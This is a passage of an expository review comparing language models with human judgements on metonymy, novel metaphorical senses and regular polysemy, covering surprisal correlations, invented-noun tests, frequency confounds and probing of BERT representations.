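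The model can interpret some phrases that don't occur in its corpus, such as "enjoy the ice cream". The corpus has examples of people enjoying eating and of people eating ice cream, so the model can infer the missing "eating". It can't interpret phrases with invented nouns, because every count for an invented noun is zero. It also can't reject bad phrases, so it produces paraphrases even for "John began the bridge", which English speakers find odd although a bridge has an obvious purpose.

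### Language models and the missing event

*Comparing Probabilistic, Distributional and Transformer-Based Models on Logical Metonymy Interpretation* (Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2020) tested four early transformer models, including BERT and GPT-2, against probabilistic models and distributional models, which represent a word by the contexts it appears in. The best transformers and some of the distributional models performed very similarly, and scores on some of the test sets were low.

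Few studies have examined larger models. Im and Lee (2024), in *What GPT-4 Knows about Aspectual Coercion*, report that GPT-4's interpretations of "begin the book" were diverse and grounded in how words are distributed in text. They think such output could help linguists refine their theories.

The most systematic recent test is in Norwegian. In *Compositionality and Event Retrieval in Complement Coercion*, Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models sentences in which Kim begins, starts, continues or finishes something. Each was followed by an incomplete sentence stating what the activity was, and the model had to supply the verb for that activity. The test combined 90 nouns, the four verbs for beginning, continuing or finishing, and three grammatical constructions, for a total of 1,080 items.

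Radaelli and colleagues accepted any accomplishment verb, meaning a verb for an action that takes time and has a natural end point, whether or not it suited the noun. "Eat" would count as a correct answer for a book, because a goat could begin eating one. Even on this lenient standard, the best model, NorLlama-3B, gave an acceptable first answer only 67 per cent of the time. A baseline that chose the verbs most strongly associated with the noun in a Norwegian corpus scored 47 per cent, and ten of the 17 models did worse.

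NorLlama-3B's answers also varied little. Across 5,400 predictions, it used only 68 verbs. "Make" accounted for 18 per cent, and the Norwegian verbs for "put", "take", "get" and "give" for another 49 per cent. "Make" is a safe answer for nearly any manufactured object, so the model may have got some answers right without taking the particular noun into account. Neither "read" nor "eat" was among its fifteen most common answers, although texts and food were two of the six categories of noun.

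In a further comparison, NorLlama-3B had higher surprisal for sentences like "Kim began the book" than for sentences like "Kim read the book". But the researchers had chosen the verbs in the second kind of sentence for their strong association with the noun, which almost guarantees this result.

These results provide little evidence about leading models, because the largest of the 17 models had only seven billion parameters. The corpora also contain few Norwegian sentences of this type. The results do suggest that small models tend to fall back on common verbs when they have to name an event that the sentence leaves out.

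### Detecting metonymy in ordinary sentences

Some researchers ask a model only whether a word is metonymic. For *ConMeC*, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) collected 6,000 sentences, each with one common noun marked. They gathered a thousand candidates for each of six types of metonymy, including a container for its contents, a place for the people in it, and a product for its producer, as when a magazine criticises someone. To find these sentences, they took pairs such as "glass" and "sip" from an earlier set of hand-written examples, had a small Llama model suggest similar nouns and verbs, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that combined them. Two annotators judged 1,715 of the marked nouns, about 29 per cent, to be metonymic.

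A program that always answered "not metonymic" would therefore be right 71.4 per cent of the time, which puts the accuracies in perspective:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple question | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, simple question | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, two-step prompt and majority vote | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o, two-step prompt | 82.6 |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 86.6 |

In the two-step prompt, the model first chose a category for the noun, such as container or location, and then followed instructions written for that category. For containers, it had to check whether the meaning had shifted from the container to its contents, and whether the sentence already named the contents. The prompt therefore described the pattern the model was supposed to recognise. GPT-4o did as well as BERT or better on containers, and the larger Llama model came close. Both did much worse than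 BERT on the two types for which Ghosh and Jiang wrote no specific instructions, those in which a cause stands for its result (a flute for its sound) or a possession stands for its owner.

Some of the errors are also disagreements about labels. The annotators marked "metropolis" as metonymic in a phrase about a Yiddish-speaking metropolis, because only people can speak a language. GPT-4o labeled it literal, since the sentence as a whole describes a city. This doesn't seem to be a failure to understand the sentence.

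Ghosh and Jiang's test of BERT gives the most useful result on generalisation. They trained the model on five types of metonymy and tested it on the sixth, a kind of test that Yu did not run. The figures below are F1 scores for the metonymic sentences. F1 combines the share of metonymies the model finds with the share of its metonymy labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Type held out | Trained on all six types | Trained on the other five |
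|---|---|---|
| Container for contents | 65.5 | 28.3 |
| Producer for product | 57.7 | 29.6 |
| Product for producer | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Location for people or activity there | 81.6 | 60.5 |
| Cause for result | 73.6 | 40.6 |
| Possession for owner | 72.5 | 39.7 |

BERT found only about one in six of the container metonymies when trained on the other types, compared with just over half when its training also included containers. Training on the other types, such as cities standing for their residents, evidently helped it little with containers standing for their contents. But the comparison may overstate the effect of including containers. The sentences use at most 418 nouns, or about 14 sentences for each, so a model trained on all six types had probably seen many of the test nouns in other sentences and could learn how each is usually used.

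### An invented word for a container

Wikipedia sentences about glasses and cities can't show whether a model would extend a pattern to a new word. Bonial and colleagues tested this with invented nouns and a choice between two meaning shifts in opposite directions.

Each of the 60 items has two short stories. For example, in one story Jim rinses a "glempkit" under the tap, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim, so a glempkit must be a container. The story ends "Then he sipped the glempkit." In the other, Jim blends a "tropmir" with milk, squirts it from a bottle, dissolves it in water and spreads it on dough, so a tropmir must be a substance. This story ends "Then he chipped the tropmir." Both endings clash with what the reader has learned about the noun. To make sense of them, the reader has to take "glempkit" to mean the drink inside the glempkit and "tropmir" to mean the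 container that holds the tropmir.

English speakers routinely use a container's name to refer to its contents, but seldom the reverse, so the expected answer is that the glempkit story sounds more natural. A parallel test uses ordinary words in pairs such as "Mary drained the bottle" and "Mary broke the wine".

Bonial and colleagues gave most of the models both options and asked which was more natural, presenting each pair in both orders in case a model favoured whichever came first. For Qwen3-32B and the base version of Llama, which was not trained as an assistant, they measured each sentence's surprisal instead and counted the less surprising one as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage of expected choices.

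| Model | Method | Ordinary nouns | Invented nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | surprisal | 87 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | choice | 90 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | surprisal | 80 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | choice | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | choice | 66 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | choice | 74 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | choice | 82 | 49 |
| Two human annotators | choice | not reported | 94 |

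GPT-4o-mini's results show most clearly why invented words matter. It scored 99 per cent on ordinary nouns but 60 per cent on invented ones, so the higher score does not show that it had fully mastered the pattern. It presumably did well on ordinary nouns because its training text contained many sentences about drained bottles and few about broken wine.

### Which scores differ from guessing

Someone guessing on 60 two-option items would get 30 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. About 95 per cent of the time, a guesser would score between 23 and 37 (38 to 62 per cent). On invented nouns, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V4-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all scored within that range, so the test gives no good evidence that these four models extended the pattern at all.

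GPT-5.4 scored 45 of 60 (75 per cent), far outside the range expected from guessing. A model that guessed would score that high less than once in 10,000 attempts, and would match Qwen3-32B's 51 of 60 even more rarely. The base Llama model's 39 of 60 is only just outside the range. If seven models all guessed, there would be about a 30 per cent chance that at least one scored outside the range, so a single borderline score is weak evidence that a model is not guessing.

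The calculation depends on how the answers are counted. Scores of 49 and 59 per cent (GPT-4o-mini got 59 on a second scoring method) don't correspond to any whole number out of 60, so Bonial and colleagues probably counted the two orders separately, giving 120 answers. If those answers were independent, the range expected from guessing would narrow to 42 to 58 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini's 60 would be slightly above it. But a model's answers to the same pair in two orders are unlikely to be independent. The items may not be fully independent either, since the 60 ordinary pairs use only six pairings of verbs, and similar repetition among the invented items would widen the range.

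Bonial and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better. The pattern in the table is consistent with this, especially since DeepSeek V4-Flash, which scored like the small models, uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for any one token. However, the best-scoring model was scored by surprisal and GPT-5.4 by explicit choice, and no two models differ only in size. The gap between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 is only six items, which could be chance.

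The human figure comes from two native speakers with graduate-level education. One gave the expected answer on 59 of the 60 items and the other on 54. They agreed with each other on 53, so they never departed from the expected answer on the same item. Two people are enough to show that the preference exists, since neither score could plausibly come from guessing, but they are too few to show how much English speakers vary. The nine-point gap between Qwen3-32B and the human average is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-5.4's 19-point shortfall is stronger evidence.

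### What a model needs to know to choose the glempkit

Bonial and colleagues describe the models as interpreting the glempkit as its contents. The test shows that the models prefer one odd sentence to another, which is a slightly weaker result. The two sentences differ in the noun, the verb and the whole preceding story. Sipping is ordinary in a kitchen scene with a stove and a cork, while chipping fits poorly with milk and dough. A model could prefer the first ending because the verb suits the scene, without inferring that Jim drank something from the glempkit. This is a particular worry with surprisal, which depends on the probability of every word in the sentence, including the verb.

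The smaller models scored near chance, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Models of that size have surely learned that people sip things in kitchens, and if that knowledge were enough to pass the test, they should have scored higher.

A control story could settle the question. It would establish an invented noun as a tool, something Jim sharpens, hangs on a hook and lends to a neighbour, and then end with him sipping it. If a model scored that ending much worse than the glempkit ending, it would have to be using the fact that a glempkit can hold a drink. Asking the model what Jim drank would be simpler still.

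### Forms that speakers avoid

Anyone who extends words to new uses also has to know which uses to avoid. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but rarely "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. Adele Goldberg and other linguists explain such gaps by statistical preemption. A speaker who keeps hearing one form where another would have made sense concludes that the other is unavailable. Children who hear "went" where they might expect "goed" eventually stop saying "goed". Word senses have similar gaps. Someone who always hears the meat called "pork" has reason not to call it "pig".

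Bonial and colleagues tested whether models hold back in this way. They relied on a 2011 experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg in which people avoided putting adjectives like "asleep" before a noun and, to a lesser degree, avoided it with invented adjectives beginning with "a-". The models chose between sentences such as "The asneld cat purred softly" and a version with "the cat that was asneld". They made the same kind of choice with "blelming", an invented counterpart of "sleeping". The figures are the percentage of cases with the adjective before the noun.

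| | "asleep" type | "sleeping" type | "asneld" type | "blelming" type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45 | 72.5 | 35 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5 | 85 | 42.5 | 50 |

With real words, all five models avoided "the asleep cat", and GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5 did so at least as strongly as people. With invented words, the difference between the two types shrank to between −7.5 and +12.5 points, compared with −26 for people. Bonial and colleagues say that GPT-5.4 shows a clear preference in the wrong direction, but its 10 points amount to four answers out of 40 and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that it showed no human-like avoidance.

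The two models scored by surprisal seem to go much further in the wrong direction, with gaps of 45 and 55 points. These figures are hard to trust because, with real words, the same method favoured the longer "that was" version in almost every pair, whichever adjective it contained. Bonial and colleagues don't explain why this bias would largely disappear with invented adjectives.

A model might fail because it had not detected that "asneld" resembles "asleep". To check, the researchers asked three of the models to sort the invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 identified 19 of the 20 restricted ones, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek identified all 20. So the models could identify the restricted adjectives when asked to, but did not use the distinction when choosing between sentences.

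A similar test used verbs. One can "sell her the book" or "sell the book to her", but "push me the box" is odd next to "push the box to me". Four sentences introduced an invented verb as a kind of selling or a kind of hauling. With real verbs, GPT-5.4 chose the "sell her the book" order 22.5 points more often for verbs of giving than for verbs of hauling. With invented verbs, this difference fell to 12.5 points, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 30 to 22.5. Most of the other models showed little or no difference with invented verbs. The two OpenAI models may have kept part of the pattern because the class here depends on meaning instead of a first letter. The results were compared with expectations from earlier studies of corpora and children's speech, not with human ratings.

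Bonial and colleagues trace the contrast with the glempkit test to what training text contains. When a word appears in a setting that doesn't suit it, the clash is in the text, and the setting usually indicates what the word must mean. A form that people avoid is absent from the text, and training to predict the next token rewards a model for expecting what does occur, so it teaches the model nothing directly about sensible alternatives that never do. A model can still learn how "asleep" is used from thousands of examples. An invented word has no such history, so the model would have to apply a restriction on the whole class.

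They also point to a later study by Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), who trained models on text from which they had removed the sentences that should preempt a wrong form. For "disappear", these would be sentences such as "she made the rabbit disappear", which should teach a learner not to say "she disappeared the rabbit". If the models learned by preemption, removing those sentences should have made the wrong form more likely. It became less likely, which suggests that the competing sentences had made the models slightly more likely to use the wrong form. Removing such sentences for all verbs at once did produce a weak effect in the expected direction.

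These experiments concern grammar and did not test whether a model avoids giving a word a new sense because another word already has that sense. If models have the same weakness with word meanings, a model might readily extend ANIMAL–FOOD to a newly named animal, using the animal's name for its meat, even after learning a separate word for that meat.

### One pattern and no metaphors

The glempkit results support the narrow claim that the larger models in the study favour at least one metonymic pattern, container for contents, even when the noun is new. Like English speakers, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 preferred using a container's name for its contents to using the contents' name for the container. The findings fit Yu's results for close semantic classes, but Yu's scores averaged both directions of a shift, whereas this test depends entirely on the difference between the two directions.

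The study has no metaphor condition, so it can't show whether the same models would do worse on metaphor. A matching test would use stories that introduce an invented noun as the name of, say, an animal's body part, and then apply it to a machine part that does a similar job. The comparison would be fair only if people found the metaphorical endings as natural as the metonymic ones, and checking that would take many more than two annotators.

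## Tests of new metaphorical senses against human judgement

Unlike Bonial and colleagues, Temerko and colleagues tested metaphors and used ordinary nouns instead of invented ones. They compared the surprisal language models assigned to new senses, such as the knee of a chair, with how acceptable people found them.

### Existing senses, new senses and nonsense

The sentences and the human ratings come from Lombard and colleagues, who followed their count of patterns in WordNet with an experiment. There are 190 sentences of three kinds:

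| Kind of sense | Nouns | Sentences | Example | Average rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 40 | 40 | "My dog chewed the tongue of my new shoes" | 72 |
| New, follows a pattern | 35 | 70 | "We can see the knee of the chair getting damaged" | 35 |
| New, follows no pattern | 40 | 80 | "My brother painted the curry of the controller in blue" | 16 |

The new senses extend seven metaphorical patterns, with five nouns for each. Besides body parts for parts of objects, the patterns include animals for artefacts ("the porcupine of the brush"), animals for people (a chess player who is a "cruel spider"), natural events for other events ("a huge tornado of claps") and physical properties for psychological ones. Other nouns in each class already have this kind of metaphorical sense, as "leg" does, but the chosen nouns don't.

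Thirty-two native English speakers rated the sentences. They read a sentence first with a dash in place of the noun and then in full, and rated it on a slider from "no sense at all" to "completely acceptable". The new senses that follow a pattern averaged 35, which is closer to the ratings for nonsense than to those for existing senses. So people find most new metaphors odd even when the pattern is familiar, and a model that gives "knee" a fairly high surprisal in the chair sentence is not necessarily wrong.

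Some of the nonsense items follow a weak pattern. To match the animal names used for artefacts (a chicken that needs more oil to function), Lombard and colleagues used words for people (a grandpa that needs more fuel to start). But their counts include a PERSON–ARTIFACT pattern with 31 words, among them "secretary", which is also a kind of desk, while the ANIMAL–ARTIFACT pattern has only 17. In both patterns fewer than one word in 200 has the second sense, so for these items the experiment compares one weak pattern with another.

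### Regularity as a proportion

Lombard and colleagues tried four measures of how regular a pattern is. The simplest, R1, counts the words that have both senses. The second, R2, divides that count by the number of words that have the first sense at all:

R2 = (words with both senses) / (all words with the first sense)

R1 and R2 can give very different results. In WordNet, 27 words such as "flood" and "wave" name both a natural event and some other kind of happening, and 303 name only the natural event, so R2 = 27 / (27 + 303) = 0.082. Another 28 words, such as "queen", name both a person and an animal, and 8,967 name only a person, so R2 = 28 / (28 + 8,967) = 0.003. The two patterns are about equally regular by R1, but the first is 26 times as regular as the second by R2. R3 and R4 are versions of R1 and R2 that give more weight to common words.

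The proportions, R2 and R4, predicted people's ratings of the new senses better than the counts did. This makes sense if people learn how reliably a word with the first sense also has the second. In Lombard and colleagues' fitted model, a rise of one percentage point in R2 adds about 2.7 points to a rating. Given the average of 35, the model predicts ratings of about 20 for new senses from the least regular patterns, barely above the nonsense, and about 77 for those from the most regular one, level with existing senses.

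The most regular pattern, physical properties for psychological ones, strongly influences the result. Its R2 is 0.211, and the next highest of the seven is 0.082. It is also the only pattern whose first sense is abstract. Among the patternless sentences that Lombard and colleagues made to go with it, people rated those with abstract nouns well above those with concrete nouns, so some of the apparent effect of regularity may come from abstractness. Lombard and colleagues say that seven patterns are too few to tell whether acceptability rises gradually with regularity or in steps.

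### Surprisal compared with the ratings

Temerko and colleagues measured each noun's surprisal in its sentence and compared the models' ranking of the nouns with the human one. A correlation of −1 would mean that the most acceptable sense was always the least surprising, and 0 would mean no relation. The strongest figure for each model was:

| Model | Parameters | Correlation with human ratings |
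|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | −0.78 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | −0.76 |
| BERT-large | 330 million | −0.68 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | −0.65 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large (multilingual) | 560 million | −0.63 |
| Multilingual BERT | 179 million | −0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | −0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | −0.65 |

Temerko and colleagues scored the BERT and RoBERTa models in three ways, which differ in how they treat words that the model splits into several tokens. RoBERTa-large's correlation was between −0.70 and −0.78 under all three, so the choice of method affected the result only slightly. The much larger Llama models did no better than BERT.

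A second measure worked poorly. Temerko and colleagues compared the embedding of each noun with the average embedding of its sentence, expecting the two to be more similar when the noun's sense was more acceptable. In RoBERTa-base, the correlation with human ratings was −0.58 at the ninth layer with the raw vectors and +0.56 at the fourth layer with rescaled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached +0.66, but that is the best of 99 combinations of layer and method, and it is inflated because the best combination was chosen on the same sentences used to score it. Temerko and colleagues recommend surprisal instead.

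They then found that surprisal differed between all three kinds of sense for both RoBERTa-large and Llama 3.1 8B, as the human ratings did. The difference between the two kinds of new sense is the important one, because dictionaries list neither a chair's knee nor a controller's curry, so a model can't tell them apart by remembering the sense. This goes further than earlier work by Pedinotti and colleagues (2021), who found that BERT gave novel metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones but did not clearly separate novel metaphors from nonsense.

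### What the overall correlation is made of

RoBERTa-large's correlation of −0.78 with human ratings pools all three kinds of sentence, whose average ratings are far apart. A model could reach a similar figure without telling apart any two sentences of the same kind, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that RoBERTa-large agrees closely with people about which new metaphors are good.

Suppose a program knew only each sentence's kind and always predicted the average rating for that kind (72, 35 or 16). Its accuracy would depend on how much ratings vary within each kind, which Temerko and colleagues don't report. If the standard deviation were 20 points (a guess, but regularity alone spreads the ratings of new senses by nearly that much), the program's predictions would have a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings, close to the best model's figure if the sign is ignored.

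Real models aren't given the labels, so they have to separate the groups of senses without them. Familiarity is enough for part of this, because existing senses, such as the tongue of a shoe, are common in ordinary text and so rank above the others. The paper doesn't report the correlation between surprisal and ratings among the 70 new senses that follow a pattern, which would be a more informative test.

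The Llama result has a different problem, because Llama reads from left to right and computes the surprisal of "knee" from "We can see the", before the chair has appeared. In five of the seven example sentences that Temerko and colleagues give for new senses, the words that force the new sense come after the noun. In those sentences, the noun's surprisal can't measure how well Llama accepts the metaphor.

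Llama's correlation was still −0.65, the same as BERT-base's. Something other than the metaphor must be contributing, possibly how well the noun fits the verb before it. "My brother painted the curry" is already strange, whatever the curry turns out to belong to, and masked models would benefit from that clue too. Temerko and colleagues say Llama did worse than RoBERTa because it lacked the right-hand context, but it seems to me at least as worrying that Llama did so well without it. Adding up the surprisal of every word in the sentence, which brings in "chair", gave Llama a similar correlation of −0.62.

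### Degrees of regularity

The comparison with R2 uses only the new senses that follow a pattern, which avoids the pooling problem. If a model has learned how regular each pattern is, its surprisal should be lower for more regular patterns. The correlations were as follows.

| | R1 (count) | R2 (proportion) | R3 (weighted count) | R4 (weighted proportion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
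| RoBERTa-large surprisal | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.18 | −0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B surprisal | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.01 | −0.30 |

Both models follow the proportions more closely than the raw counts, as people do. Temerko and colleagues describe Llama's figures as almost identical to the human ones for most measures. I think this is the best evidence in the study that models pick up the patterns themselves. This evidence is still indirect, because a model may respond to how abstract the physical properties are, or to the wording of the sentences, rather than to regularity.

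The human correlation of 0.53 is probably also too low for a fair comparison, because it seems to come from individual people's ratings, which are noisy. A correlation equals the slope of the fitted line times the spread of the predictor, divided by the spread of the ratings. Lombard and colleagues' slope of 269, a spread of 0.07 in R2 and the spread of 35 points in single ratings give 269 × 0.07 / 35 = 0.54, or 0.53 with unrounded values. Averaging the ratings for each sentence would give a higher human correlation, and the models would then look less human.

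When Temerko and colleagues grouped the patterns into low, medium and high regularity, human ratings differed between all three groups. The models' surprisal differed between the low group and each of the others, but not significantly between medium and high. They take this to mean that models are more coarsely sensitive to regularity than people are. This may be right, but the model test had only 70 observations, against 1,120 in the human test if that also used single ratings. With so few sentences, the model test could miss a real difference between medium and high regularity.

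### Word frequency and novelty ratings

Surprisal also depends on how common a word is, and two studies from Bielefeld University have looked at how much this matters for metaphor. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, by Omar Momen and three colleagues, uses 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Crowd workers had compared the words four at a time, each in its sentence, and chosen the most novel and the most conventional. Each word has a novelty score between −1 and +1 based on these choices.

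More novel metaphors tended to have higher surprisal, but the correlation was only moderate and weakened as models grew, from 0.42 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.29 for Llama 8B. The same models showed the opposite trend on a controlled set from a 2009 study of brain responses by Lai and colleagues, in which each of 104 words ends one sentence with a conventional metaphor and another with a novel one. Given one novel and one conventional use at random, the smallest GPT-2 gave the novel use the higher surprisal 64 per cent of the time, and Qwen 14B did so 75 per cent of the time. The weaker correlation in larger models may therefore not mean that they understand new metaphors less well.

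Word frequency can help a model predict human judgements only in the set from ordinary text, where the metaphors being compared are different words and people tend to judge the rarer ones more novel. In the controlled set, both uses involve the same word, so a model has to rely on the context.

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested this explanation on the same 15,155 words with Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same text in the same order. Word rarity alone had a correlation with novelty of about 0.66 when measured in English generally and 0.63 when measured in Pythia's own training text, so the source of the counts made little difference. Surprisal had a weaker correlation with novelty, at 0.45 for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 0.31 for the largest (12 billion).

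They also followed the smallest model through training. Its surprisal matched the novelty ratings best after only 128 of about 143,000 training steps, with a correlation of 0.62. At that stage, surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with the word's rarity in the training text. The model had learned how common words are but not much about using the sentence around them, which produced the closest match to human ratings. As it learned to use context, the correlation with the ratings fell to 0.45. So a close fit between surprisal and novelty ratings in ordinary text may be very weak evidence about how a model handles metaphor.

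### Does frequency explain the result for new senses?

Temerko and colleagues found almost no correlation between human ratings and word frequency (0.04). Surprisal correlated with frequency at −0.21 for RoBERTa-large and −0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, so common words tended to have somewhat lower surprisal.

The human correlation of 0.04 is marked as statistically significant, which it could not be with only 190 observations, so it too probably comes from single ratings. Averaging the ratings would raise it, but only to about 0.07 at most, because the three kinds of sentence differ so much. People don't seem to have rated these sentences by how common the noun was.

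This limits what frequency can explain, because a third variable can produce a correlation between two others only if it is related to both, and frequency is barely related to one of them. With frequency held constant by the standard partial-correlation formula, RoBERTa-large's correlation with the ratings is about −0.79 and Llama's is about −0.66, both almost unchanged. The calculation is rough because the published figures mix two kinds of correlation coefficient, but no reasonable correction would change the conclusion.

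Lombard and colleagues matched the two kinds of new sense for the frequency and length of their nouns, so frequency can't easily explain the difference between the knee and the curry. They did not match the existing senses, so frequency may have some effect on those results.

Frequency matters much more in the Bielefeld ratings than in those of Lombard and colleagues, probably because the raters answered different questions. In the Bielefeld data, people chose the most novel of four metaphors. Nearly all the metaphors were conventional (only 353 of the 15,155 scored 0.5 or more), and an unusual word is an obvious reason to choose one. Lombard and colleagues asked whether a sentence made sense. "Curry" is a common word, and its use in the controller sentence is as novel as any, but it is still nonsense. Evidence that surprisal is a poor guide to novelty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that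 it is a poor guide to plausibility.

The objection still applies to comparisons between models. If one model's surprisal fits human ratings better than another's, its surprisal may depend more on frequency, or the model may be better at using context, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations. Temerko and colleagues plan a regression to separate the effects of regularity, frequency and length.

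Momen and colleagues also contributed a way for a left-to-right model to use the whole sentence. They show it the sentence with a blank, then the complete sentence, and measure the word's surprisal in the second copy. With this method, Qwen 14B gave the novel use in Lai's set the higher surprisal 78 per cent of the time, up from 75. The gains were uneven, and the GPT-2 models did worse on that set. Applied to the chair sentence, the method would at least give Llama the mention of the chair before it evaluated the knee.

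### Accepting a sense and knowing what it means

Low surprisal for "knee" doesn't show which part of the chair a model takes the knee to be. A person might think of the bend where the seat meets the front legs, or of a joint in a folding chair. A model could give the noun a fairly high probability because knees and chairs often appear in the same sentences, without linking it to any part of the chair. The human ratings don't show which part people had in mind either, since nobody asked the 32 raters what they thought the knee was.

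Asking models to define a new sense would be a stricter test. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) does this for historical changes in meaning, giving models sentences that use a word in a new sense and having them write a definition. The same could be done with the knee and the tornado of claps, and people could judge whether the definitions fit. For established senses, Temerko, Gamallo and Garcia (2026) are building a dataset of ten regular metaphorical patterns in natural sentences. Most of those senses will have appeared in models' training data, so the dataset will be better suited to studying how models represent metaphor than to testing whether they can extend it.

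### The missing comparison with metonymy

These results make it hard to argue that language models can't handle regular metaphor at all. Models far smaller than today's leading ones assign lower surprisal to a new sense that follows a pattern than to one that doesn't, and this surprisal falls as the pattern becomes more regular. Yu's models did badly on distant classes, but they were trained on a tiny fraction of the text that RoBERTa saw, and they had to choose the right token out of a hundred, which is much harder than ranking a plausible metaphor above nonsense.

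Yu's main claim compares metaphor with metonymy, but the English sentences contain no metonymies. Temerko and colleagues also used French data that does include them, from *Regular polysemy and novel word-sense identification* (2023). For that study, Lombard, Huyghe and colleagues made up new senses for French words, following six metaphorical and six metonymic patterns. For example, "troubadour" metaphorically means a portable music player, and "legs" metonymically means people to carry a message. No French database like WordNet was available for measuring each pattern's regularity by counting, so 27 specialists in French vocabulary estimated it from 1 to 7.

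Temerko and colleagues removed the metonymies, which left 42 sentences, and found no significant correlation between the surprisal of the French words and the human ratings. Whole-sentence surprisal gave a significant correlation in only one of a dozen tests, −0.32 for a multilingual model. These results are weak evidence that surprisal fails to track the ratings, because with 42 sentences a true correlation of −0.3 would reach significance only about half the time. The French researchers had also kept only the seven most plausible words out of ten for each pattern, which narrows the range of ratings and makes any correlation harder to detect. The 42 sentences (six patterns with seven words each) all appear to be new metaphors, so this is the study's closest test of whether surprisal tracks ratings within one kind of sense.

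Running the models on the 42 metonymies as well would have made it possible to compare metaphor and metonymy directly. The materials suit this comparison, because the specialists judged the metaphorical and metonymic patterns about equally regular (averages of 3.7 and 4.0), and people found the new senses about equally plausible (4.5 and 4.6 out of 7).

People did, however, notice new metaphors more often than new metonymies. In the main French experiment, 156 students read sentences and decided whether each one contained a word in a new sense. According to the fitted statistical model, they noticed about 74 per cent of the new metaphors and 42 per cent of the new metonymies for patterns of average regularity, and this difference did not depend on regularity. A language model that assigned somewhat higher surprisal to new metaphors than to new metonymies would therefore match human behaviour.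 Its difficulty with metaphor would be a failing only if the gap were wider than the human one.

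## How sense relations and metaphor are represented inside models

Surprisal measures how a model reacts to a new sense, but not the knowledge behind the reaction. Two kinds of knowledge could help with a sentence like "The wit is dry". One is a general signal, shared across words, that a word is being used metaphorically. The other is knowledge of particular mappings, for example that words for temperature also describe feelings. The general signal alone would not be enough to interpret the sentence, because it doesn't indicate what "dry" means. Researchers have looked for both by measuring the vectors inside models and by altering them.

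### Sense analogies in BERT

Li and Armstrong (2023), in *Probing the Representational Structure of Regular Polysemy*, asked whether the vectors BERT computes after ordinary training already contain the kind of regularity that Yu's analogical training imposes. They took between 10 and 26 words from each of five patterns: animal and meat, container and content, location and organisation ("England is far", "England instituted reforms"), artefact and information, and process and result. For each sense of a word, they averaged BERT's vectors over sentences that annotators had labelled with that sense. They discarded about 30 per cent of the film dialogue lines they had collected, such as "Go get the chicken", because the annotators could not settle on one sense.

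They then posed analogies between senses, such as which sense stands to chicken the meat as salmon the animal stands to salmon the meat. Their method scores each candidate sense by multiplying its similarity to chicken the meat by the probability that it is an animal sense. A classifier trained on the pattern's other words estimates that probability. If chicken the animal has a probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, and lobster the animal has 0.9 and 0.6, their scores are 0.72 and 0.54, so the method correctly picks chicken the animal.

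Accuracy was higher for all five patterns than for two control groups, one of homonyms and one of randomly chosen polysemous words, some regular and some not. It also differed between most of the patterns, and Li and Armstrong conclude that regularity comes in degrees, as Lombard and colleagues did from counting words. Similarity between the two classes did not explain the differences between patterns. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.34, opposite in sign to Yu's, but five patterns are too few to establish the direction.

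The similarity step is easy partly because the two senses share a word, whatever the sense pattern. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the activity of neurons in nine models on 407 nouns and verbs. Two senses of one word produced more similar activity than two synonyms did. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for two senses of one word and 0.076 for synonyms. Fewer than 1 per cent of neurons responded very differently to a word's two senses. Chicken the animal therefore resembles chicken the meat partly because the word is the same, a clue that Yu's invented tokens removed.

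The classifier needs only to separate animal uses from meat uses, which it could do even if every word shifted in a different direction between the two. A simpler check by Li and Armstrong gives better evidence for a shared shift. They took the arrow from one sense to the other for each word, then measured the angle between the arrows for each pair of words. The results followed the same order, though a few differences were no longer significant.

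Their most surprising finding is that a classifier trained on any one of the five patterns, such as animal versus meat, did better than the controls on the other patterns. Swapping the basic and extended senses usually lowered accuracy. These results hint that extended senses in general have something in common. Li and Armstrong tentatively suggest that it is a shift from concrete to abstract, but this can't be the whole explanation, because meat is as concrete as a chicken. All five patterns are standard cases of metonymy, so the experiment doesn't show whether metaphors share this common feature.

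### Swapping vectors between two sentences

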